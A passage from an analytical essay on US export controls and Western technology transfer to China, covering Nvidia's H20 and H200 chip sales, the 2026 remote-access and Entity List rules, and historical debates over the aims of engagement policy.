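Lutnick was defending a decision that many Republicans disliked, and he gave another reason for it. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons makers need, and he said the H20 was part of the deal to get them flowing again. In August Trump added a financial motive by announcing that the government would take 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. Still, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued publicly that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Dependence was a real part of the administration's thinking, though it is impossible to know what it would have decided without the magnets.

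### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20, and Nvidia's only better chips were its newest generation, Blackwell. In less than five months, the administration had gone from offering China Nvidia's fourth-best chip to roughly its second-best.

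The legal change came in January 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would stop refusing such chips by default and judge each application separately, provided that it met a list of conditions:

- The chip had to score below 21,000, have memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second, and already be on sale in the United States.
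- The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
- Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment before it left the country.
- The Chinese buyer had to control who used the chips remotely, and the exporter had to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

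The new policy applied only to exports from the United States itself, so chips made in Taiwan had to travel to America before going to China. This allowed officials to test the chips and charge a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States. The government could not tax them on the way out because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In explaining the rule, the Bureau cited the need to maintain "technological superiority" and to ensure that the buyer's computing capability did not exceed America's. It did not mention Chinese developers, their software or Huawei. The cap on shipments fits the Bureau's stated aim better than it fits Lutnick's. A government that cared only about dependence would want Nvidia to sell enough chips to leave Huawei without customers, so it would be unlikely to limit sales. The rule looks like a compromise between officials who wanted China to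 rely on American chips and officials who wanted to limit how many it got.

### Why Beijing held back

The dependence strategy could work only if China was willing to buy the chips. Two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but American legislators had proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, which gave Chinese officials some reason to ask. Beijing then urged companies to avoid the H20. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior Chinese leaders and helped turn them against the chip.

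Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to October 2025. By May 2026 it had shipped no H200s, although Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Shipments then began, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

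On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips, but did not say why or for how long. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

Beijing's reluctance was probably a major reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would cover only 80,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Nvidia had either not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold or counted it elsewhere.

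The Chinese companies wanted the chips because they were short of computing power, but their government did not want them to rely on an American supplier. It had seen Washington ban the H20 and allow it again within three months, and an American cabinet secretary had said on television that the purpose of selling to China was to make it dependent. A government trying to build its own chip industry would then be foolish to let that industry's largest customers settle on the foreign product.

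### Nvidia's case and its critics

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that controls meant to protect the United States were hurting it. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to about 50 and that Chinese rivals had gained talent, money and determination. He wanted China's AI researchers, a large part of the world's total, to build on American technology so that their work would run best on American chips wherever people used it. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

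He also used the older "run faster" argument, that sales to China pay for the research that keeps America ahead. This is now the weakest part of the case. Nvidia's revenue rose by 103 per cent over the year to the October quarter, as Tao and Chi (2026) reported in the Global Times, and the $2.4 billion from China was about 2 per cent of the total. Nvidia cannot plausibly say, as a supercomputer maker could in the 1990s, that it needs Chinese orders to pay for its next model.

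The critics argue that Chinese laboratories have capable engineers and plenty of electricity but are held back by the supply of good chips. In July 2025 twenty former officials and policy specialists, including Matthew Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, urged Lutnick to stop the H20 sales. They thought the chip's strength in running models made it more dangerous than its score suggested, and they expected it to help the Chinese armed forces as well as Chinese companies. Critics considered the H200 worse because a laboratory could also train large models on it.

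Much of the disagreement is about whether American chips replace Huawei's chips in China or add to them. If a Chinese company buys one fewer chip from Huawei for each American chip it gets, Huawei loses revenue and experience, as Huang argued. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, selling American chips to China increases the country's computing power without weakening Huawei.

Beijing's behaviour in 2026 gives some support to each side. It held back 600,000 chips, probably because it feared that they would displace Chinese ones. But the companies' eagerness to buy them shows that Huawei was not meeting demand. Large imports would probably have given China more computing power immediately and weakened Huawei later. How to weigh these effects depends on how soon one expects the computing power to matter.

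### Renting what China could not buy

Until November 2026 the controls had a large gap. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wanted 5,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, which no American official would let it import:

1. A data-centre company in Malaysia buys the chips.
2. The laboratory rents them.
3. Its engineers log in from Beijing and train their model.

The chips never enter China, and in most cases nobody needed a licence for the rental.

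*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, was meant to close this gap. Since it took effect on 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. In the rule, the Bureau uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a September executive order requires.

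Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how to measure "significant". The threshold is a combined score of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s, across all the chips such customers use. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings. An operator that bought its chips for other purposes needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

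Under the rule, officials will judge applications for these rentals case by case. They exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. The Bureau was concerned that a Chinese company could use rented chips to train or run models that help design weapons, conduct cyber-attacks or spread disinformation.

The rule is hard to reconcile with the dependence strategy. A Chinese engineer who rents Nvidia chips located in Malaysia uses the software that Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to need, and Beijing cannot hold those chips at the border. If keeping Chinese developers on American technology had still been the priority, overseas rental would have been the best way to do it. By November the administration was more worried about how much computing power those developers had.

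The administration may not have had a single view, though. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau stated, unusually for a government department, that its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Bureau still committed the United States to promoting "the global adoption of American technology", but for legitimate commercial purposes. Morrison Foerster also noted the attention on chip smuggling and predictions that Congress would examine the administration's record closely.

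### Five more countries and tighter rules for chip plants

The Bureau also required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer's customers were, because it saw a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export-control system. The Bureau also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from Biden's last week in office that Trump's officials had never enforced.

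Other changes affect companies that design chips and have them made abroad. In 2024 investigators found TSMC-made parts in Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC was barred from supplying Huawei. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered them. The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required foundries to presume that any advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless they had good evidence that it was not.

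A foundry could overcome the presumption if the government trusted the designer, or if the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which the rule treated as too few for a powerful AI processor. An H100 has 80 billion. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the limit was to rise to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Like the two-generation limit, this one rises over time, but it does so on published dates.

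In November 2026 the Bureau removed some of these ways out for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, so that the US government could oversee companies using advanced plants in third countries. This part of the rule was aimed at Chinese companies' ability to get their own designs made, not at Nvidia's sales.

### Megaspeed

On 23 November the Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Most of them belong to the Megaspeed group, a Singapore data-centre business that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American companies now need a licence to sell controlled technology to any of the seven (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds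 Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026), and officials will refuse applications by default.

The officials cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes from the text that they did not find that any diversion had taken place. Adding a company to the Entity List requires only a risk.

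Officials were slow to act on the risk. They opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected a site, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The listing came 17 months later. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that the company was still not on the list on 10 November 2026, and that the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case and was conducting a criminal investigation.

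Prosecutors sometimes prefer other agencies to wait, because a public listing can warn suspects or complicate a trial. The delay could also mean that Commerce was reluctant or slow to act. Officials gave no reason for it in their statements. Because Nvidia was already refusing to sell, the delay may not have let many more chips through.

### A customer rather than a competitor

The American government wanted China to have some AI chips in 2025 and early 2026. Part of its reason was strategic, which had not been true of the trains, the reactors or the licences for SMIC. This could count as a recent counterpart to Reagan's policy, although Reagan's officials wanted to strengthen China and Lutnick wanted to keep it as a customer. He was offering finished chips, while Washington continued to withhold factory tools. A buyer learns much less from finished chips than from designs or tools.

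Officials hoped that Chinese firms would use American chips and therefore not learn to make good ones of their own. On mastery, this was the opposite of the aim in the original claim. Lutnick wanted to make learning seem unnecessary. Supporters of the denial policy also wanted to stop Chinese firms from learning, but by keeping equipment, engineers and foreign foundries away from them.

Washington did not want Chinese AI chips to sell around the world either. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors could break American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Two months later, at the time of Lutnick's interview, the same department was trying to keep Nvidia's chips on sale in China.

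## What the cases show about intent

No Western government in the six cases set out to turn Chinese firms in general into suppliers to the world. One did set out to strengthen China's own technology for reasons of national power, but only in the 1980s. The table uses the four grades of intent, from "sought" down to "not considered".

| Case | Who decided | What China received | Purpose stated at the time | Transfer | Mastery | Worldwide sales |
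|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War releases, 1979–89 | White House; CoCom allies | Computers, dual-use equipment, some military technology | A counterweight to Moscow; for allies, orders and oil | Sought, for strategic reasons | Partly sought; limited at the frontier and in military fields | No sign that anyone sought them |
| Satellites and supercomputers, 1988–2001 | White House, Commerce, Congress | Launch contracts, finished computers | Exports; restraint on Chinese missile sales | Sought, mainly for commerce | Limited for rockets; some military risk accepted | Launches accepted under a quota |
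| Trains and reactors, 2004–18 | Companies, with their governments' backing | Designs, documents, training | Orders and jobs | Sought, to win the orders | Accepted for reactors; limited by the train makers | Japan competed; Washington accepted, then limited; Britain briefly helped |
| Chip manufacturing, late 1990s–2016 | US licensing departments | Machines and materials | Civilian exports without military help | Sought, mainly for commerce | Accepted below the frontier | Foreseen and accepted, on thin evidence |
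| Huawei, 1990s–2019 | Mostly companies; British officials | Chips, software, advice, joint research | Usually none; in Britain, trade and investment | Mostly no decision | Little considered in Washington; Britain sought safer engineering | Limited by Washington; accepted by Britain |
| AI chips, 2022–26 | White House, Commerce | Finished chips | A larger lead; for a time, Chinese dependence | Limited, then partly sought, then limited again | Limited | Limited |

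Governments usually wanted the sale more than they wanted the buyer to learn from it, and they hardly ever wanted the buyer to export. These preferences matched what they stood to gain. A sale pays the seller at once, but a buyer who masters the technology may not need to order again, and one who starts exporting also takes the seller's orders in other countries.

Reagan's officials had a strategic reason to want China to master some technology, because a stronger China would tie down Soviet forces. Sales to China were not their main concern, and Chinese exports would not have served that strategic aim.

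The table makes the choices look simpler than they were, since American departments often disagreed. The six cases also overrepresent technologies that an official had to license, buy or ban at some point. Most commercial technology needed no such decision, and governments probably thought even less about what Chinese firms would do with it.

### Five explanations

The need for a counterweight to Moscow explains the American decisions of the 1980s very well. In *Aaron Friedberg on What the U.S. Got Wrong About China* (Barboza 2022), Friedberg said that American aims before the end of the Cold War were "almost entirely strategic" and included building up China's scientific and industrial base. The need for a counterweight does not explain the actions of America's allies, who wanted orders and oil, or anything after 1991.

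James Mann, who reported from Beijing in the 1980s, sees a change of motive at the same point. In an interview in *从接触到竞争* ("From Engagement to Competition"; Mann and Levine 2025), he said that Western governments played down human rights in the 1980s because they needed China's help against the Soviet Union, and in the 1990s because they wanted its market. The export cases show the same shift, though he was not discussing technology.

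**A wish to change or bind China** appears in several cases but decided few of them. Reagan made his support conditional on reform, Clinton's officials used satellite licences to bargain over missiles, and the trusted-customer programme rewarded chipmakers for avoiding military work. Howard Lutnick's plan to keep Chinese developers on American chips was also an attempt to bind China. The hope that trade would make China freer mattered more for what officials left undone, and was part of the reason they saw no need to worry about a company like Huawei. It does not explain the trains or the reactors, which governments promoted for jobs.

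**Commercial gain** explains the most cases: the satellites, the computers, the trains, the reactors, the chipmaking tools and most of what companies sold to Huawei. It also helps to explain why these policies lasted. In *Miscalculating on China, With Aaron L. Friedberg*, Lindsay's interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Friedberg said that groups profiting from trade with China strongly opposed anything that might disrupt it. But commercial gain doesn't explain cases where a government passed it up. Washington did so when it restricted Nvidia, and when it held up licences for SK Hynix's plant in Dalian although the company's American subsidiary, Solidigm, was considering building two chip plants in New York State.

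**Pressure from Beijing** best explains why the train makers and Westinghouse handed over designs instead of only selling finished products. It does not explain why their governments agreed, since a government can tell its companies to refuse. Pressure also played some part in the H20 decision, through China's control of rare-earth magnets, and in Britain's reluctance to block Huawei. It cannot explain the H200 sales, because Beijing itself was holding the chips back.

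**Inattention** explains much of Huawei's early history, and why American departments failed to study the combined effect of thousands of separate chip-equipment licences. Friedberg told Lindsay that the policy had gone onto "autopilot", that the September 2001 attacks diverted leaders' attention, and that officials who questioned engagement risked their careers. Foot and King (2019), in *评估中美关系的恶化*, an article on worsening US-China relations, likewise found that Barack Obama's administration was slow to recognise how serious China's technological challenge was.

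Inattention does not fully explain the Obama years. Kim (2023), in *A Twenty Years' Crisis?*, notes that Obama's officials saw advanced products taking a growing share of trade with China and still chose not to tighten export controls. To that extent, they accepted the result. Inattention does not explain the 1980s at all, when the Joint Chiefs predicted the danger in writing, or the case of the AI chips, which cabinet officials argued about in public.

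No single explanation fits all six cases, partly because each explanation accounts for something different. Commercial interest explains why governments usually approved the deals, Chinese pressure explains why some deals included designs, and inattention explains why nobody assessed their combined effect. None of the five explanations implies that the West wanted Chinese firms to win world markets.

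### A gamble, a folly or neither

Most of these sales took place under the policy of engagement. Friedberg and Mearsheimer both think engagement failed, but they disagree about how foolish it was to try it.

"Engagement wasn't a blunder, it was a gamble," Friedberg told Barboza. In his account, the policy after the Soviet collapse rested on three expectations: that China's leaders would come to see the existing international system as serving their interests, that their economy would rely increasingly on markets, and that a growing middle class would push for political freedom. The United States kept forces in Asia in case this went wrong. Friedberg thinks the policy was always unlikely to succeed, because the Communist Party understood what the West hoped for and was determined to prevent it. He blames Washington less for taking the gamble than for failing to check whether it was working.

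For the 1980s, Friedberg can cite government papers such as the State Department memorandum of 1981. For the later period, he relies in these interviews on presidents' speeches, theories popular at the time, and what Chinese leaders told one another. One of them, Chen Yun, compared the market to a bird the party had to keep in a cage. These sources are good evidence of the mood in Washington and of Beijing's aims, but they are little help in explaining why an official approved a particular export. The Hudson Institute's *Fooling Ourselves in the Far East*, which discusses Friedberg's argument, concedes that the strategy was "never fully and explicitly articulated".

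Mearsheimer thinks the outcome was predictable because a country with China's population would turn wealth into military power and then try to dominate its region, whatever its system of government. He argues that after the Cold War Washington should have offered China worse trade terms, kept it out of the WTO, and strictly controlled exports in fields such as aerospace and electronics while Chinese companies were still mostly copying.

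People who quote the harshest critic of engagement on the folly of building up China often miss that he exempts the Cold War. He writes that American leaders "wisely" helped China grow when they needed it against Moscow, so he approves of the one period in which Washington deliberately strengthened China's technology.

Mearsheimer's evidence for the later period consists of speeches by four presidents, the business campaign for China's WTO entry, and a counterfactual. Obama's 2015 statement that it was "in the interests of the United States to see China grow" is clear evidence that he wanted a richer China. Mearsheimer cites no rule, licence or directive to support his claim that technology flowed "with few limits". He is partly right, since American officials refused very few exports of chipmaking machines. But they also set launch quotas, guarded satellites and tried to keep Chinese chip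 plants behind.

The counterfactual also depends on America's allies. Mearsheimer thinks Washington could have used sanctions and security guarantees to make them take a harder line. That would have been difficult in the 1990s, when a German company was winning orders that Hughes had expected to get and no other government in the Wassenaar Arrangement saw a problem with selling China chipmaking tools.

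In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, Johnston (2019), a political scientist at Harvard, rejects the standard by which both men judge the policy. He reviewed what officials had said. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, told senators in 1997 that political progress in China would be "gradual, at best, and is by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said that year that commercial diplomacy was not an adequate human rights policy. George W. Bush predicted in 1999 that trade would create expectations of democracy, but added that there were no guarantees.

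Johnston also uses diplomats' recollections. Chas Freeman, who worked on China policy from Nixon's presidency to Clinton's, recalled that the policy's aim was almost entirely to change how China behaved abroad. Johnston thinks engagement did fairly well by that measure. In 1997 Clinton listed six areas, from arms control to the environment, in which he expected China to join international arrangements. Johnston finds that Chinese support increased in all of them except human rights.

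*Matters of Record* (Thomas 2019) similarly concludes that engagement was "not primarily aimed at changing China, but rather focused on benefitting America". It draws on Clinton's four main speeches on China, his seven national security strategies and his memoirs. As Thomas points out, Clinton said in 1998 that he did not believe commerce alone would inevitably make China freer. Critics usually quote his speech of March 2000 instead, in which he spoke of the "genie of freedom" while asking Congress to make China's normal trade status permanent.

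The best evidence of intent among Thomas's documents is the security strategy of 2000, because Clinton published it after he had won the vote and no longer needed to persuade anyone. In it, he promised American jobs, Chinese economic reform and a better understanding of the rule of law, but not democracy. The strategies also called for stronger Chinese intellectual property rules, a request that a government would be unlikely to make if it wanted Chinese firms to have American technology on any terms.

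Some of the evidence for this view is weaker. Diplomats looking back on a policy that disappointed them have reason to remember their hopes as modest. Early in 1997 Clinton said of growing liberty in China, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this, generously, as a forecast of pressure on the regime, not of democracy. Thomas accepts that Clinton expected some liberalisation and that declassified papers may yet change this account.

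On the whole, the record supports Johnston and Thomas on the main point. Liberalising China was a real hope, but only one of several aims and seldom the one that settled a decision. In *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making*, which draws on 134 interviews with American China specialists, McCourt (2022) found that everyday policymaking did not depend on liberal change in China. McCourt also argues that the debate after 2017 made engagement look more like a single coherent policy than it had been. If so, attributing a single purpose to engagement, whether naive or cunning, is risky.

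### If we don't sell, others will

Kim disputes a different part of Mearsheimer's argument, that anyone thinking in terms of power would have opposed engagement. If the United States refuses to trade with China while Europe and Japan continue, China loses little because it can buy elsewhere. Europe and Japan gain orders that American firms would have won. The United States is then weaker relative to all three, including China, so a government that cares only about relative power should trade unless it can make the others stop.

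According to Kim, presidents used this argument repeatedly between 1994 and 2015. In 1994 the State Department knew that none of China's main trading partners would join the United States in raising tariffs, and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had just signed contracts worth $3 billion in Beijing. Clinton warned in March 2000 that if Congress rejected the trade bill, "our competitors reap these rewards". Kim shows that the public reasons Clinton and Bush gave fitted realist logic as well as liberal hopes, though he does not claim that either was secretly a realist. He acknowledges that the argument gave Clinton a convenient excuse for playing down human rights.

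Sincere or not, these statements show whom the speakers saw as rivals. When Clinton and members of Congress spoke of competitors, they meant companies in Europe, Japan and elsewhere that might capture the Chinese market. They were defending the trade bill as a way to sell to China, so it would have been odd for them to plan at the same time for Chinese firms to become global suppliers.

The argument is weakest where the United States could have stopped others from selling to China. It had little chance of preventing Kohl from selling trains or aircraft, but it did stop TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020.

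### Three policies that people confuse

A government can help China grow richer without giving it any technology, for instance by charging low tariffs on Chinese shirts. It can let a company license a train design to a Chinese factory without wanting the factory to sell trains in Jakarta. Wanting Chinese firms to supply the world with their own technology is a third aim, and showing that a government had it requires separate evidence, such as loans for Chinese exporters or contracts that give them rights in foreign markets. Of the six cases, Britain's offer of a reactor site to CGN comes closest to this third aim.

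The three are easily confused in conversation. Barboza asked Friedberg whether the United States had not wanted China to build up its capabilities, citing China's WTO entry, American factories there, technology transfer and places for Chinese students at American universities. But he ended by describing the goal as a China "rich enough to buy our goods", which suggests only that the United States wanted a customer. Friedberg himself says that trade and investment left China far richer and stronger. He is surely right, but that result does not show what the United States intended.

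Mearsheimer's quotation from Obama has the same limit. It supports the first policy, slightly supports the second and does not support the third. In May 2001, George W. Bush gave three reasons for trading with China, none of which required a Chinese company to succeed abroad: the American economy, democracy and national security.

Even by the account of the policy's critics, China's success in high technology was the opposite of what Washington had planned. In a report on China's industrial plans, Rubio's Senate office (2023) wrote that the main commercial goal of expanding trade was to give American companies better access to Chinese consumers. According to the report, the United States was supposed to make more of the advanced goods, but China is capturing that production instead.

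The three policies affect one another. A richer country can spend more on research, and a firm that has absorbed a foreign design may well try to export. An official who supported the first policy could have foreseen the third, and some did. In the table's terms, that official accepted the result, which is grounds for criticism but does not prove a plan.

### How Chinese writers explain it

Many Chinese writers reject the idea that America built China up. They say Washington welcomed China as a customer and a cheap place to manufacture, then became hostile when Chinese companies began to compete. The fullest statement of this view is a South China Morning Post column, *US didn’t ‘engage’ China to make it rich and free*. It argues that American corporations moved production to China for profit and kept most of the money, leaving Apple's Chinese manufacturers a margin of only 3.6 per cent of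 the cost of an iPhone 7. It attributes the partnership to the logic of capitalism and the later hostility to the logic of empire.

Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, made much of the same case in a debate with Mearsheimer, which the state-run Global Times published as *'No flashpoint in Cold War as dangerous as Taiwan is today'* (Hu and Gu, 2021). Wang said that Western countries had made huge profits from China's WTO entry, and he objected to Americans who treat China's development "as if it were a gift". He also complained that Huawei had suffered from American jurisdiction although it was ahead in 5G. But he blamed the quarrel more on the end of an era of globalisation than on a deliberate American turn against a competitor.

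Other scholars make the second half of the argument more forcefully. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, and her co-author Wang hold that American policy moved quickly from limited exchange to suppression after 2017. In *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* (2025), they attribute the change to American panic at losing dominance as the technology gap narrowed. Segal, in *Seizing Core Technologies*, found wide agreement among Chinese analysts in 2019 that Washington was trying to contain China. Most of these analysts denied that the containment was a response to Beijing's industrial policies or to the theft of trade secrets. Zhou Xiaoming, a former diplomat, predicted that it would become normal and intensify.

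*美国战略探析与中美关系前景展望* (2024), an article in a Chinese economics journal, is less harsh. It describes the Clinton years as a time when both governments believed in markets and open trade, and when Washington was willing to wait for China to join the world economy despite the differences between the two countries' systems.

The first half of the Chinese reading fits the cases from the 1990s to about 2016 well, and it agrees with what Clinton told Congress. It does not fit the 1980s, when Washington wanted more than customers. Wang himself counts the defeat of the Soviet Union among America's gains from engagement.

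The second half fits some cases better than others. When the US Energy Department tightened its rules in 2018, it openly named two Chinese reactors that competed with American products. But protecting American profits is a poor explanation for the controls that affected Huawei and Nvidia. The United States had lost its own large makers of telephone networks about ten years before it cut Huawei off, and American chip companies lost one of their best customers when it did. Nvidia also lost sales because of US controls.

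Cai and her co-author have the better argument here because they write about dominance rather than profits. When Jake Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States needed as large a lead as possible, he gave a reason that a Chinese critic would call hegemony and an American official would call security, and the cases cannot settle which word is right. They are evidence against a sudden betrayal, since Washington limited Chinese launches in 1989 and Chinese chip plants by 2001, when relations were much better and Chinese firms were far behind. China's own conduct also contributed more to the change than most of Segal's analysts acknowledged. The number of Chinese rules tying market access to technology transfer peaked several years before Washington's tariffs.

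## What past intent does and does not imply for export controls

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling defined export controls as a way to reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify the costs, according to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. By that test, whether a control is right does not depend on whether the rival was given the technology or stole it. Arguments about export controls often start from whether Washington built China up or let it happen, but what officials once intended matters only if it changes what a control would achieve now or what it would cost.

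### Four arguments from history

Even if the West deliberately transferred technology to China, it does not appear to have made a firm promise that export controls would break. The 1980s come closest to a bargain, since Reagan offered China technology and wanted it to stay independent of Moscow and keep reforming. But he never promised to go on selling, and the first condition became irrelevant when the Soviet Union broke up. In the later cases, the nearest thing to a promise is the trusted-customer programme of 2007, which offered Chinese companies easier access for as long as they avoided military work. Even a government that had made a firm promise would have to consider the consequences of breaking it. If Beijing would retaliate by withholding rare-earth magnets, that is an equally good reason to hesitate whether or not anyone in 1983 meant to help China.

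*Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative think tank American Compass, starts from the opposite premise, that the transfer was a mistake. It says the result of past dealings "has always been the same": technology transfer, rapid gains by favoured Chinese firms and lost American leadership. American Compass wants Washington to apply that lesson by banning sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. "Always" is too strong, given how China's factories struggled with the Spey engine. A bigger problem is that the worst cases involved blueprints and training, while Nvidia sells finished chips. Even if teaching Chinese firms to make a technology was a mistake, it doesn't follow that selling them the finished product is one too.

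Anyone who argues from the old mistake to a ban has to show that American chips would help China more than the sales would help the United States. Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic made that kind of claim in Senate testimony, calling access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has an interest in the answer. But his claim is about present effects, so whether it is true does not depend on what earlier presidents wanted.

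A third argument is that Washington never intended China to catch up, so today's controls merely enforce an old policy. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the best support for it in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024). He writes that the United States had for decades let China buy older chipmaking equipment while keeping the best for allies, and that neither Trump nor Biden fundamentally changed this. He also notes a large exception. Biden's officials meant to end the "sliding scale", the moving limit that had let China buy better equipment as the industry advanced.

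An old policy can also be a bad one. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that early attempts to limit China's access to chips, including talk of keeping it "two generations behind", inspired China to try harder to build its own industry. If so, enforcing the old policy more strictly might make China try harder still.

The last argument is that the transfer succeeded, so denial comes too late. This is plausible for telephone networks and high-speed trains, which Chinese firms now export, but much less so for chipmaking machines. By Allen's figures, Chinese companies had only 3.2 per cent of the world market for these machines in 2023. Controls cannot undo what SMIC's engineers have learned, but they may still limit how many AI chips China has next year. The cases show how far Chinese firms had got by a certain date, but whether denial is too late depends on how much further they would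 get without new imports.

### Whether anyone believes Washington

History is more useful for assessing credibility, since other governments judge American promises and threats partly by what Washington did before. Of the two main policies towards China, dependence works only if Chinese buyers trust that the chips will keep coming, while denial works better if suppliers and allies trust that Washington will keep blocking sales.

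In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telephone-equipment maker ZTE from American chips. The next year Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory-chip maker, began removing American products from its supply chain, an effort that occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. Allen points out that no significant American controls applied to the company at the time, so it was acting on what it thought the United States might do.

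Trading H20 licences for magnets did further damage. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* contrasts such trading with an earlier practice in which controls "were never treated as bargaining chips". This slightly overstates the difference, since American officials in the 1990s openly used satellite launches as an incentive. But they did so to get China to stop selling missiles, a security aim closely connected to the technology. A Chinese official who watched the H20 deal could reasonably conclude that future controls were negotiable and that future supplies were not secure.

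Sam Bresnick, a researcher on military AI, worries more about the first of those lessons. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), he argues that Beijing's restrictions on rare earths frightened Washington into a technology détente that may give up long-term advantage for short-term stability.

Allies have their own reasons to doubt Washington. Biden's officials described their approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls have since grown to cover large parts of the chip and computing industries. South Korean chipmakers also saw Washington grant their Chinese plants trusted status and then call that status a loophole. Allied governments have not copied the American rules that reach foreign-made goods, according to CSIS's *Balancing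 the Ledger*, so their companies may be able to keep trading with China through overseas subsidiaries. A European minister deciding whether to close that route will want to know whether Washington might soon license American firms to take the business.

### A poor record of forecasts

The cases also show how badly people forecast what Chinese firms would learn, though the Joint Chiefs were roughly right in 1983 to expect slow progress at first and possibly serious trouble after the turn of the century. Later observers did worse. In 2004, a scholar of Chinese technology doubted whether China could develop enough technology of its own to compete in world markets in the near or medium term, but in 2008 SMIC was one generation behind American chipmakers.

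Beijing erred in the other direction. It aimed to supply 70 per cent of its own chips by 2025 and reached about 30.

Forecasts about controls have been no better. *Hard Then, Harder Now* collects press verdicts on the sanctions against Huawei, including "lethal blow" and "decimated", that look premature now that the company has recovered. A month before the October 2022 controls, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned of unintended harm to American firms if Washington also restricted older equipment. Washington mostly left older equipment alone, and the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Much of this growth came from customers stockpiling because they expected tighter rules.

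Some policymakers also felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry, Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) notes that in 75 years of export controls, governments and scholars have seldom evaluated their effectiveness rigorously. That may be one reason for all these errors.

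### A small model of substitution

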